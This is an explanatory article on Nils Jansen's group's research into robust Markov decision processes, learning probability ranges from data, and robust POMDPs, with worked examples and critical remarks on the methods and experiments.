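# Nils Jansen's work on robust Markov decision processes and learning under model uncertainty

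## Planning when the probabilities are known only within ranges

Nils Jansen is a computer scientist at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and Radboud University in the Netherlands. He combines machine learning with formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a system meets its specification. His 2015 doctorate at RWTH Aachen University was on finding bugs in systems that behave partly at random, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*. He moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016 and to Radboud in 2017, and has held the chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods at Bochum since November 2023, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *ERC Starting Grant 2023*. Radboud also made him a professor in September 2025. The European Research Council funds his project "Data-Driven Verification and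 Learning Under Uncertainty". In his 2024 lecture slides, *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty (Meets Neurosymbolic AI)*, Jansen describes his group's mission as increasing the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Nearly all of the research is joint work, much of it led by Marnix Suilen and by Jansen's former doctoral student Thom Badings.

### Markov decision processes and where their probabilities come from

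The work starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decision-making. An MDP lists the possible states of the world and the actions available to the agent in each. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′), which depends only on s and a. For a delivery drone, the state might be its position and the action a heading, with the probabilities describing where a gust may push it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward.

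Value iteration finds the best policy by improving a guess. It usually starts with every unknown value at zero and recomputes each one from its neighbours, over and over, until the numbers stop moving:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + sum over s′ of P(s′) · V(s′) ]

Suppose a drone has a single manoeuvre for crossing a gap. With probability 0.8 it reaches the far side, which is worth 10. With probability 0.1 it ends up back where it started, and with probability 0.1 it crashes, which is worth 0. The first round of updates gives the starting point a value of 8, the second gives 8 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.8, the third gives 8.88, and the value settles near 8.89. If the agent has several actions, the best is the one with the highest value once the updates have settled. Many versions multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, which guarantees that the updates converge to a single answer.

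All this assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice they are often estimated by counting outcomes. If an action led to some state in 13 of 20 trials, the natural estimate is 0.65, though the true probability may well be 0.7. An outcome that never occurred in the trials gets probability zero. Small errors at each step compound over a long path. If an agent believes it survives each step of a 50-step route with probability 0.99, it expects to complete the route about 60 percent of the time. If the true probability per step is 0.97, it succeeds only about 22 percent of the time. A second route that succeeds half the time would then look worse on the estimates, even though it is more than twice as likely to succeed.

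In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey that Jansen co-wrote, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) warn that errors in the probabilities accumulate along a path and may change which policy is best. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) were blunter in an earlier article with the same main title, calling the solutions of MDPs "of limited practical use" because they are so sensitive to estimated parameters.

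More data would narrow the gap between 0.99 and 0.97, but it would not change the actual chance of failure at each step. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a position paper from Jansen's group, illustrates the difference with a car. If the same force is applied twice, the car will not reach exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can track. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and ordinary probabilities describe it well. The car's mass may also be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. This is missing knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, and a better measurement would reduce it.

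Badings and colleagues accept the Bayesian approach of assigning a probability to each possible mass and averaging when somebody knows how likely the different masses are. Without that information, they argue, nothing justifies treating the mass as random, and a plain range is a more honest description. An MDP with uncertain transition probabilities combines chance with ignorance, since the agent does not know the exact probabilities. The ranges need not come from a shortage of data. In the survey, Suilen and colleagues stress that whether more observations would narrow them is a further assumption, which depends on the application.

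### Nature as the opponent

A robust MDP replaces each exact set of probabilities with an uncertainty set, the collection of transition probabilities considered possible. The simplest kind is the interval MDP, in which every transition has its own lower and upper bound. The bounds also constrain one another, because probabilities must add up to one. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Since the second probability is at most 0.4, the first must be at least 0.6, even though its stated lower bound is 0.5.

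Planning in such a model amounts to a game. The agent picks an action. An imagined opponent, known in the literature as nature, then picks from the uncertainty set the probabilities that are worst for the agent, and the next state follows from those. Nobody supposes that the wind is hostile. The point of the game is the guarantee it yields: a policy's average result against the worst allowed probabilities is a floor under its average result against any others in the set, the true ones included. The update rule, known as the robust Bellman equation, gains one minimisation:

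V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s,a) + min over allowed P of the sum over s′ of P(s′) · V(s′) ]

The result is the worst-case value, and the policy that attains it is the robust policy. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the optimistic value, which assumes the probabilities most favorable to the agent.

Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out this game and its solution in 2005. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem used past observations to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, say 95 percent, and then computed the policy with the best worst case over that region. The policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that confidence. In its simplest form, the equation also lets nature choose separately for each state and action, so it ignores any dependence between the probabilities.

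For interval MDPs, the inner minimum can be computed by sorting the successor states by value, even though an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many distributions. Suppose an action leads to three states with values 0, 5 and 10, and their probabilities lie in the ranges [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.4], respectively.

Nature first gives every state its lower bound, which uses 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 of the probability and leaves 0.6 to distribute. It then goes through the states from worst to best and raises each probability as far as its upper bound and the remaining probability allow. The state worth 0 rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which uses 0.4. The remaining 0.2 goes to the state worth 5, which rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the state worth 10 stays at 0.1. The procedure for the optimistic value is the same, but goes from best to worst.

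| Next state is worth | Allowed range | Worst case | Point estimate | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Value of the action** | | **3** | **5** | **6.5** |

If a second action yields 4 for certain, an agent that trusts the point estimate compares 5 with 4 and gambles, while the robust agent compares 3 with 4 and takes the certain 4. The robust agent gets 1 less on average than it would by gambling if the point estimate is right, and 1 more if the worst case holds. Neither agent knows the true probabilities, so neither can tell which choice is better; the robust agent has only secured the better worst case. An optimistic agent would also gamble, because its best-case estimate is 6.5. Optimism is a poor rule where failure has serious consequences, but learning algorithms use it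 for exploration because it leads the agent to try actions it knows little about.

In a full model, the algorithm has to sort the states by value again in every round of value iteration, because their values change. In the earlier drone example, suppose the probability of getting across the gap is known only to be between 0.7 and 0.9, and the probabilities of returning to the start and of crashing are each between 0.05 and 0.2. In the worst case, the drone crashes with probability 0.2, returns to the start with probability 0.1 and gets across with probability 0.7. The value then converges to about 7.78, compared with 8.89 under the exact probabilities.

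### Hidden states and turbulent air, 2020 to early 2022

Before the group's 2022 paper on learning the ranges, Jansen and his co-authors extended robust planning to two harder settings. In one, the partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and gets only signals, such as a sensor reading that is right 95 percent of the time. Even with exact probabilities, no algorithm can find the best policy for every POMDP when the time horizon has no limit. In *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020) therefore considered only policies without memory, which choose each action from the latest signal alone. They wrote the search as an optimisation problem, in which robustness requires a constraint for every allowed choice of probabilities. There are infinitely many such choices, but they form a flat-sided shape, and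 checking its corners is enough.

Their largest test was a model of aircraft collision avoidance with 175,861 states. They asked for a policy that avoids a collision with probability at least 0.93. The solver took 137 seconds when the sensor was right with probability exactly 0.95, 637 seconds when that probability could lie anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95, and 1,314 seconds for the range from 0.75 to 0.95. When they raised the required probability of avoiding a collision to 0.95, they found no policy for the widest range within the one-hour limit.

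The number of corners can grow exponentially. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) found a formulation that avoids listing them, which let them give the policies a small memory. Their main case was a spacecraft that can move among 36 orbits to avoid other objects. The probabilities of switching into the intended orbit and of locating the objects correctly could lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. In the trajectories they compared, a policy without memory changed orbit 17 times, while one with five memory states did so only 4 times. When they computed policies for single assumed probabilities and tested them against the whole range, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. That figure is a worst case over a very wide range, so it measures how vulnerable such a policy is to errors in the assumed probabilities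 and does not predict what would happen on a typical flight. The method improves a candidate policy step by step and checks each candidate exactly against the full range, but it may stop at one that is only locally best.

The other setting was continuous motion, where position and speed take infinitely many values. Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, divided the space into regions and made each region a state of an interval MDP. Each action steers the vehicle towards the centre of some region, and is available only if the vehicle can do this from every point of its current region. Where the vehicle actually lands also depends on turbulence. Without assuming a particular distribution for the turbulence, the researchers drew samples of it, counted how many landed in each region, and turned each count into a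 range that contains the true probability with a confidence they set at 99 percent. If the resulting worst-case value was too low, they doubled the number of samples and tried again.

They tested this on a simulated drone that had to reach a goal within 64 time steps without hitting an obstacle. The model had 25,515 regions and between 9 and 24 million transitions. For comparison, they built an ordinary MDP using point estimates from the same samples, then ran both controllers in 10,000 simulations for each sample size. The success probability computed from the point-estimate model was well above the rate its controller achieved. The worst-case probability from the interval MDP stayed below the achieved rate at every sample size, and it exceeded their target of 0.75 from 3,200 samples on. The result assumes that the samples are independent, that the distribution of the turbulence does not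 change over time, and that the vehicle's motion follows linear equations.

Jansen announced in February 2022 that this paper had won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference AAAI, which received 9,251 submissions that year. However, the paper's guarantee covered each range separately, and being 99 percent sure of each of several million ranges is not the same as being 99 percent sure of all of them together. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* with a guarantee for the interval MDP as a whole, and they also removed the limit on the number of time steps. To handle models with hundreds of millions of transitions, they merged states with similar chances of success and gave each merged state the lowest chance among its members, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes it somewhat more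 cautious.

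## 2022: learning the ranges from data while staying ready to act

In the 2021 drone study, Badings and colleagues sampled first and planned afterwards. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (NeurIPS 2022), by Suilen, Thiago Simão, David Parker and Jansen, combined sampling and planning in one loop. The agent learns the ranges while it acts, and a user can interrupt it at any time and get a robust policy based on the data so far.

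### The loop

The loop starts from an interval MDP with very wide ranges and a goal, such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the robust policy for the current ranges, together with its worst-case value.
2. Stop if that value is good enough.
3. Otherwise, compute the optimistic policy, which assumes the most favourable probabilities in the ranges, and follow it in the real environment for one or more runs.
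4. Count the outcomes and update the ranges.

The user receives only the robust policy. The optimistic policy collects data by leading the agent to try actions with wide ranges. As those ranges narrow, the actions either turn out to be good or no longer look promising. The agent takes risks while exploring this way, a problem that Jansen's group took up in later work.

If the user asks for, say, a 90 percent chance of reaching the target, the loop can stop automatically once the worst-case value passes 0.9. If the user wants the best possible result, a person has to decide when to stop, because the agent cannot determine whether it has already found the optimum.

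To save computation, the agent updates the ranges and both policies only after it has collected enough runs to double the count for some action or transition. It also ends a run once it reaches the target or can no longer do so, so it learns only the transitions that matter for the goal.

The method's main assumption is that the agent knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. For example, it knows that a step east on a slippery grid may end one cell to the north, but not how often. Each uncertain transition's probability starts with a range from ε to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number (0.0001 in the experiments). The true probability may be smaller than ε, since later updates can reduce the lower end of the range.

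Suilen and colleagues illustrate the process with an action that leads to one state with probability 0.1 and to another with probability 0.9. Partway through learning, the range for the first state is [0.2, 0.4], which excludes the true value because the agent has seen too few outcomes. Later the range becomes [0.05, 0.17], which includes it. How often a range excludes the true value, and how wide the ranges must be to prevent this, depend on how the agent turns counts into ranges. Suilen and colleagues compare two methods for doing so.

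### PAC intervals and a corrected formula

The standard method puts a margin of error around a point estimate. Suilen and colleagues computed the point estimate by maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which adds imaginary observations to the real counts. Their settings amount to nine imaginary observations of each possible outcome. If an action with two outcomes led to the first in 13 of 20 trials, the raw frequency is 0.65, but the MAP estimate is (13 + 9) / (20 + 18), or about 0.58. The imaginary observations pull early estimates towards an even split and have less effect as real data accumulate. They also keep the estimated probability of every possible outcome above zero.

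The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result on how far an average of independent trials can stray from its true value. For N trials, the half-width of the range is

√( ln(2/γ_P) / 2N )

where γ_P is the chance of error allowed for a single transition. The result is a PAC interval, short for "probably approximately correct". To be right about the whole model with probability 1 − γ, the method divides γ by the number of uncertain transitions and gives each an equal share. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model has 1,450 uncertain transitions. After 100 trials of an action, the half-width is about 0.25, so an estimate of 0.55 only places the true probability between 0.30 and 0.80. Narrowing the half-width to 0.05 takes about 2,500 trials of that action. The size of the model matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm: with half as many transitions, the half-width would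 still be 0.24.

The formula in the conference version wrongly divided the half-width by the number of transitions instead of dividing the error rate. In the example, this gives a half-width of about 0.0001. After 100 trials, the observed frequency of an event with probability 0.55 is typically off by about 0.05, so a range that narrow would almost never contain the true probability. Suilen and colleagues corrected the formula in a later version of the paper. Suilen's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, which Jansen co-supervised, also gives the correct formula.

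Suilen adds conditions for the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent trials, but the steps of a run depend on one another. Strehl and Littman had already proved that the bound still holds if it is used only to limit the probability of particular sequences of outcomes. The agent must also be able to return to every state and action any number of times, for instance by restarting.

The inequality concerns the distance between the true probability and the raw frequency, but the paper centres its ranges on the MAP estimate, so the stated confidence is not exact until the imaginary observations have little effect. The formula also allows an error rate of γ for only one check of the model, so a user who checks after every round and stops at the first satisfactory value runs a greater risk of error than γ.

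### Linearly updating intervals

The method that Suilen and colleagues favour, linearly updating intervals (LUI), drops the stated confidence in exchange for speed and flexibility. It goes back to work by the statisticians Gero Walter and Thomas Augustin from 2009. Each range carries a strength, which is the number of earlier trials that the range counts as being worth. If an outcome occurs k times in N new trials, each end of its range moves to

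new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N)

where n is the strength. This is a weighted average of the old end and the observed frequency k/N, so a stronger range moves less.

Each range has two strengths, a smaller and a larger one. When the new frequencies fall inside the current ranges, the update uses the larger strength, which gives the old range more weight. A frequency outside its range is a prior-data conflict, and the update then uses the smaller strength so that the new data count for more. The check covers all outcomes of an action together. If any frequency falls below the lower end of its range, the update uses the smaller strength for all the lower ends, and it does the same for the upper ends if any frequency exceeds its upper end. After each update, both strengths grow by N.

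Take an action with two outcomes, and suppose that the environment changes after the first ten trials:

| | First outcome | Second outcome | Strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0.0001, 0.9999] | [0.0001, 0.9999] | 5 and 10 |
| After counts of 7 and 3 | [0.35, 0.85] | [0.15, 0.65] | 15 and 20 |
| After counts of 2 and 18 | [0.21, 0.42] | [0.58, 0.79] | 35 and 40 |

In the first update, the frequencies 0.7 and 0.3 lie inside the starting ranges, so n is 10. The lower end for the first outcome becomes (10 × 0.0001 + 7) / 20, or 0.35, and the upper end becomes (10 × 0.9999 + 7) / 20, or 0.85. In the second update, the frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9. The first lies below 0.35 and the second above 0.65, so they conflict with the current ranges and n is 15. The new lower end for the first outcome is (15 × 0.35 + 2) / 35, or 0.21.

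The range for the first outcome has moved a long way, but it still excludes the observed 0.1. If every later batch of 20 trials also splits 2 to 18, the lower end keeps approaching 0.1 from above without reaching it. After ten such batches the range is [0.12, 0.15]. LUI therefore adapts to the change, but it does not guarantee at any stage that the range contains the current probability.

The conflict did not widen the range either. Suilen and colleagues present widening as an advantage of the method, and it can happen when only one end of a range switches to the smaller strength. With two outcomes and these starting ranges, however, a conflict at one outcome's lower end is always a conflict at the other's upper end too, so both ends use the same strength and the range narrows. An illustration in Suilen's thesis shows a two-outcome range growing from [0.65, 0.75] to [0.1, 1.0] after a change,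 which the rule as stated would not produce.

Even in a stable environment, LUI ranges shrink faster than the data justify. Their width falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of trials, while the sampling error falls only in proportion to 1/√N. If an outcome has a true probability of 0.5 and all the data arrive in one batch, the probability that the range contains 0.5 is about 63 percent after 100 trials, 22 percent after 1,000 and 7 percent after 10,000. The misses become tiny, since a frequency based on 10,000 trials is usually within 0.01 of the true probability, and the range converges to the true probability in the long run. Small misses may do little harm in planning. Still, LUI's worst-case value is an estimate that tends to be cautious, whereas the value from PAC intervals is a true lower bound with a stated probability.

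Suilen and colleagues prove that the updates always leave a usable model. Possible transitions never disappear, because the numerator contains n times the old lower end, which keeps a lower end above zero if it starts there. The ranges for an action also continue to allow probabilities that add up to 1, provided they did at the start. After an update, the upper ends add up to (n × their old sum + N) / (n + N), which is at least 1 whenever the old sum was. The same argument shows that the lower ends never add up to more than 1.

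### Limiting the weight of old data

Without a limit on the strengths, new data barely change the ranges of an agent that has learned for a long time. After 10,000 trials of an action, the strengths are about 10,000, and 20 new trials move the ends of a range by only 0.2 percent of the distance to the new frequency. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strengths. With caps of 20 and 30, the same 20 trials move the ends half of the distance if they conflict with the current range. Suilen compares the cap to a sliding window that discards old data, and notes that it removes the theoretical guarantee of convergence to the true probabilities. The ranges can still become narrow with the cap in place.

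The agent must also detect when the environment has changed. If it always follows the optimistic policy, it may never try the action that has become best. In the experiments with a changing environment, the agent therefore takes the optimistic action with probability 0.8 and divides the remaining 0.2 equally among the other actions.

PAC intervals have no comparable remedy, since Hoeffding's inequality assumes all samples come from the same distribution. LUI can follow changed probabilities, but only for transitions the model already lists as possible, so it can't add a new path when a door that was always locked is opened.

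### Experiments

Suilen, Simão and Parker wrote the software on top of PRISM, a tool for verifying probabilistic models. Suilen and colleagues tested it in six simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Advance through 30 states; the best action advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns the agent to the start | Reach the end in as few steps as possible |
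| Grid | Cross a slippery 10 × 10 grid; a move goes the intended way with probability 0.55 | Reach a corner without falling into a trap |
| Aircraft | Climb, descend or hold altitude as another aircraft approaches | Pass without a collision |
| Bandit | Choose among 99 actions with success probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99 | Succeed as often as possible |
| Favourable betting | Make six bets, starting with 10 coins and winning each bet with probability 0.8 | End with as many coins as possible |
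| Unfavourable betting | The same, but winning each bet with probability 0.2 | End with as many coins as possible |

They compared four learners: LUI, PAC intervals, MAP estimates without ranges, and a modified version of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2010 that explores optimistically. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with up to a million runs through the environment per repetition. After each update, they measured how well the learner's current policy would do under the true probabilities.

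LUI was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, although PAC intervals did about equally well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, the best policy needs about 69 steps on average, but choosing the worst action only in the last state before the end raises this to about 1,300, because nearly every attempt sends the agent back to the start. LUI and PAC both chose wrong actions after about five runs, probably because of poor estimates late in the chain, and recovered within about 100 runs. UCRL2 made the same kind of mistake after about 1,000 runs and recovered only after about 100,000.

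Suilen and colleagues attribute UCRL2's slowness to its broader exploration, but their modification probably contributed. The original algorithm limits the total error across all outcomes of an action. The modified version allows the same margin for each probability, although the error in any one probability can be at most half the total. The margin is also very large. In a model with 100 states and four actions, after a million steps, the formula needs about 460,000 trials of an action to reach a half-width of 0.25, for which the PAC formula needed 100. Suilen notes that this is not an exact implementation of UCRL2, so the comparison is weak evidence against the original algorithm.

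In the unfavourable betting game, only the MAP learner went wrong, and it needed almost 10,000 runs to recover. The best policy in this game is never to bet, which is also what a cautious agent does when it knows nothing. The three range-based learners therefore had the right policy from the start, and their success is due more to the game than to how well they learned.

Suilen and colleagues do not state, in the paper or in the notes that accompany the code, whether the PAC results came from the wrong formula or the correct one. Under the wrong formula, the half-width in this game would be about 0.001 after one bet. A single win would raise the MAP estimate to 10/19, or about 0.53, and with a range that narrow, even the robust policy would start betting. The PAC learner never did, which suggests that the experiments did not use the formula as printed, though it does not establish which formula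 they used.

The researchers also compared each learner's predicted result with the result its policy actually achieved. For the range-based learners, the prediction is the worst-case value. MAP estimation often predicted better results than its policies achieved. The three range-based learners' predictions were usually cautious, with some exceptions, which are to be expected because the ranges may not contain the true values. LUI did best overall on this measure because its predictions were close to the actual results. Its results also depended little on the initial strengths, as tests of six settings between 5 and 50 on the grid showed.

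To test adaptation, Suilen and colleagues swapped the chain's probabilities after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs, which made the best action the worst. They left out PAC intervals, whose guarantee is meaningless after such a change, and gave the MAP and UCRL2 learners comparable caps on old data. Only LUI reached the optimal policy both before and after the swap, and it adapted faster with lower caps. Random exploration was necessary, especially on the chain. The researchers also switched the betting game from favourable to unfavourable. Both tests involve a single abrupt change between environments with the same possible transitions, so they do not show how LUI copes with gradual drift or frequent changes.

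The models were also small. The grid has 100 states and the betting game 300, with about 1,500 transitions each, compared with millions in the 2021 drone model. The agent learns the probabilities for each state and action separately, so it can't use what it learns about slipping in one grid cell to estimate slipping in the next. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) addresses the large number of interactions that learning with PAC guarantees can require by using factored models, which describe a state through several separate variables.

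## 2024: the survey and the assumptions that decide what "worst case" means

The 2022 learning loop uses interval MDPs, in which nature picks the probabilities for each state and action separately and may pick again at every step. Other rules for nature can give the same agent a different worst-case value. Suilen and colleagues explain these rules and their consequences in their 2024 survey, subtitled "A Place Where AI and Formal Methods Meet".

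Suilen and colleagues wrote the survey because the research had split between two communities. Many of the newer algorithms come from AI and operations research, while the more mature software comes from formal methods, above all the model checkers PRISM and Storm, which are less familiar to AI researchers. They argue that theory from one side could improve the tools of the other, and that better tools would make more ambitious applications possible. PRISM and Storm were themselves limited in 2024, supporting basic interval MDPs but few other kinds of uncertainty set.

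### Rectangular uncertainty sets

The survey's running example has three states. In state 0 the agent chooses between two actions. Action a leads to state 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Action b leads to state 1 with probability q and otherwise to state 2. From state 2 the agent returns to state 0 with probability r. Suilen and colleagues put three different uncertainty sets on these numbers:

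| Allowed values | Rectangular? | Policy that suffices | Computing a policy's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q and r each between 0.1 and 0.9 | By state and action | No memory, no randomness | Polynomial time |
| p between 0.1 and 0.4, q = 2p, r between 0.1 and 0.9 | By state | No memory, but randomness | Polynomial time |
| p between 0.1 and 0.4, q = 2p, r = p | No | Memory and randomness | NP-hard |

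In the first set, nature's choice for one action has no effect on its choices elsewhere. In the second, p and q move together, but both belong to state 0. In the third, a choice in state 0 also fixes what happens in state 2.

The results in the last two columns come from Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem and apply to discounted reward and convex sets. A set is convex if every mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed. Polynomial time means the number of computation steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Without convexity, computing the worst-case value is NP-hard in all three cases, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

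Independence helps because the robust Bellman equation minimises separately for each state and action, which works only if nature can make each choice independently. Suppose that in the third set a low p hurts the agent and a low r helps it. Nature then has to trade one effect against the other, and the choice that hurts the agent most depends on how often it visits each state, so the minimisation has to cover the whole model at once.

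A modeller can restore independence by ignoring the links and keeping only the ranges: p from 0.1 to 0.4, q from 0.2 to 0.8 and r from 0.1 to 0.4. The worst-case value is still a valid lower bound, since every combination in the third set remains allowed, but it may be low because nature can now also choose combinations that never occur.

Like intervals, the commonly used L1 sets are rectangular by state and action. An L1 set limits the total change in probability across all outcomes of an action. Suppose the estimated probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for states worth 0, 5 and 10, and the absolute changes may add up to at most 0.4. Nature moves 0.2 from the best state to the worst, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the value of the action falls from 5 to 3.

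### Whether nature sees the agent's action

When the outcomes of two actions depend on the same probability, it matters whether nature picks that probability before or after seeing the agent's action. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision. Action a leads to state 1 with probability x and otherwise to state 2. Action b leads to state 2 with probability x and otherwise to state 1. Nature picks x between 0.1 and 0.9. Payoffs of 50 in state 1 and 100 in state 2 reproduce the survey's results.

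If nature sees the action, it chooses x = 0.9 after a and x = 0.1 after b. The agent then reaches the lower-reward state with probability 0.9 whichever action it takes, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature has to choose x without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between a and b. It then reaches each state with probability 0.5 whatever x is, so its expected reward is 75.

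The agent gets the extra 20 only if it randomises. An agent that always takes action a is still guaranteed no more than 55, because x = 0.9 remains in the set and is the worst case for that policy. This is why deterministic policies no longer suffice when a set is rectangular only by state.

The results for such sets assume that nature does not see the action, and Suilen and colleagues point out that papers often do not state this. The assumption is reasonable for many physical causes. For instance, if x depends on the wind, the wind does not change with the manoeuvre a drone chooses.

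### Fixed or changing probabilities

A robust model must also specify whether nature can change the probabilities over time. Under static uncertainty, nature picks them once and must keep them whenever the agent returns to the same state and action. Under dynamic uncertainty, it may pick again on every visit. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. The uncertainty is static when it comes from a dented rotor blade that makes the drone drift with an unknown but constant probability, and dynamic when it comes from wind that changes during the flight.

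The 2022 learning loop mixes the two rules. Its environments have fixed transition probabilities, except in the tests with a deliberate change, but robust value iteration lets nature choose the worst-case probabilities again at every step. Iyengar proved in 2005 that both rules give the same value when the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action and either the reward is discounted or the number of steps is limited, so the mismatch does no harm.

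In the earlier example of the drone crossing a gap, the drone faces the same outcomes with the same values each time it falls back to the start, so the probabilities that were worst on the first attempt are worst again. Letting nature change them between attempts therefore does not make the worst case any worse. This argument relies on the agent's behaviour depending only on the current state, but in these models no other kind of agent can do better.

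Another choice is whether the agent learns the probabilities before it commits to a policy. Suilen and colleagues describe a drone that has to fly on a random day, with weather records that show how likely different conditions are. If the operator can check the weather first, the drone can have a separate policy for each kind of day. If not, a single policy has to cope with all of them, which is usually harder to compute. They warn that using a robust MDP may be too cautious here, because it optimizes for the worst weather in the set without using the records.

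### When the agent cannot see the state

In a POMDP the agent usually does better if it remembers earlier signals, so its behaviour no longer depends on the current state alone. Bovy and colleagues prove that static and dynamic uncertainty can then give different values, even if the set is rectangular by state and action. Their example amounts to a guessing game with two biased coins, P and Q, whose chances of heads, p and q, are up to nature. The agent picks action a or b without seeing the toss:

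| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin P | a pays 200 | b pays 100 |
| Coin Q | b pays 200 | a pays 100 |

The other action gives no reward. Before choosing, the agent sees one of two signals, blue or orange, with equal probability. After orange, the coin is always Q. After blue, it is P with probability 0.9 and Q with probability 0.1.

Suppose nature has to fix p and q before the signal. After blue, the agent picks a with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. Coin P is then worth 66⅔ whatever p is, while coin Q is worth 33⅓ + 100q, so a low q is worse for the agent. After orange, the agent picks a with probability 0.7 and b with probability 0.3. Coin Q is then worth 70 − 10q, so a high q is worse for the agent. The effect of q is ten times as strong after blue, but coin Q turns up ten times as often after orange, so the two effects cancel and the agent expects 66⅔ whatever nature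 does.

If nature may choose after the signal, it can set q to its lowest allowed value, 0.1, after blue and pick a different q after orange, so the effects no longer cancel. The agent does best to change its policy after orange to 2/3 and 1/3, which makes coin Q worth 66⅔ at any q. The agent's guaranteed value drops to 65½.

The difference is small, but an agent that plans for the wrong rule can lose more. If q may be as high as 0.9 and nature can react to the signal, an agent that keeps the first policy is guaranteed only about 62.7.

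Each round of this game has a single toss, so q never changes during a round. Nature gains because it can use the signal that the agent's behaviour also depends on. This explanation is consistent with an earlier result by Takayuki Osogami, which the survey cites, that the two rules still agree for discounted reward without a time limit if nature has no memory.

Bovy and colleagues treat static and dynamic uncertainty as the two ends of a scale they call stickiness. For each uncertain probability, a stickiness function determines when nature's choice becomes permanent, depending on what nature has observed and what the agent did. In their example, a city tries out different positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and later settles on one, so the chance of detection can change at first and is fixed afterwards. Suilen (2026) notes in the May 2026 lecture slides *Robust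 Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the dynamic value is a cautious lower bound for the others. This follows because nature has the most freedom when nothing sticks.

Earlier papers had used different, unstated rules. Bovy and colleagues classify the two 2020 methods for robust POMDPs by Jansen and his co-authors as static, meaning nature chooses before it sees the agent's action. They classify four approaches from other groups as dynamic, meaning nature chooses afterwards. One of the four describes a fixed but unknown model, but its algorithm solves the problem for changing probabilities. Worst-case values from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model. In one example without hidden states, changing only the order of moves gives a value of 150 if nature moves first and 30 if the agent does.

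### Robust POMDPs as games

Bovy and colleagues make the rules explicit by translating every robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players take turns and each sees only its own signals. The game tracks the true state and every probability nature has committed to. Any pair of policies has the same value in the game as in the original model.

They prove that, over a limited number of steps, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies that neither player can gain by deviating from. The agent therefore has a policy that attains the best possible worst-case value. Standard theorems did not settle whether such an equilibrium exists, because nature can choose from infinitely many probabilities. The proof does not cover discounted reward without a time limit, and in 2026 Suilen still listed the game semantics for that case as an open problem.

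*Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) added a translation in the opposite direction, from games to robust POMDPs. The result covers logical goals, such as reaching a target or avoiding a crash forever, when uncertainty is dynamic and the uncertainty sets are rectangular by state and action. Known results about games therefore carry over. For example, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can avoid a crash with certainty, though this may take exponential time. No algorithm can decide whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability, even for ordinary POMDPs.

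### Testing policies against a capable opponent

Evaluating a policy in a robust POMDP requires finding nature's worst-case response, which is hard to compute. In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Krale, Bovy, Jansen and colleagues find this response by solving an equivalent MDP, in which only nature makes choices because the agent's policy is fixed. The method was accurate in their experiments.

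They also adapt two bounds from ordinary POMDPs. No policy's worst-case value can exceed either bound, so if a policy's value is close to one of them, searching for a better policy can gain little.

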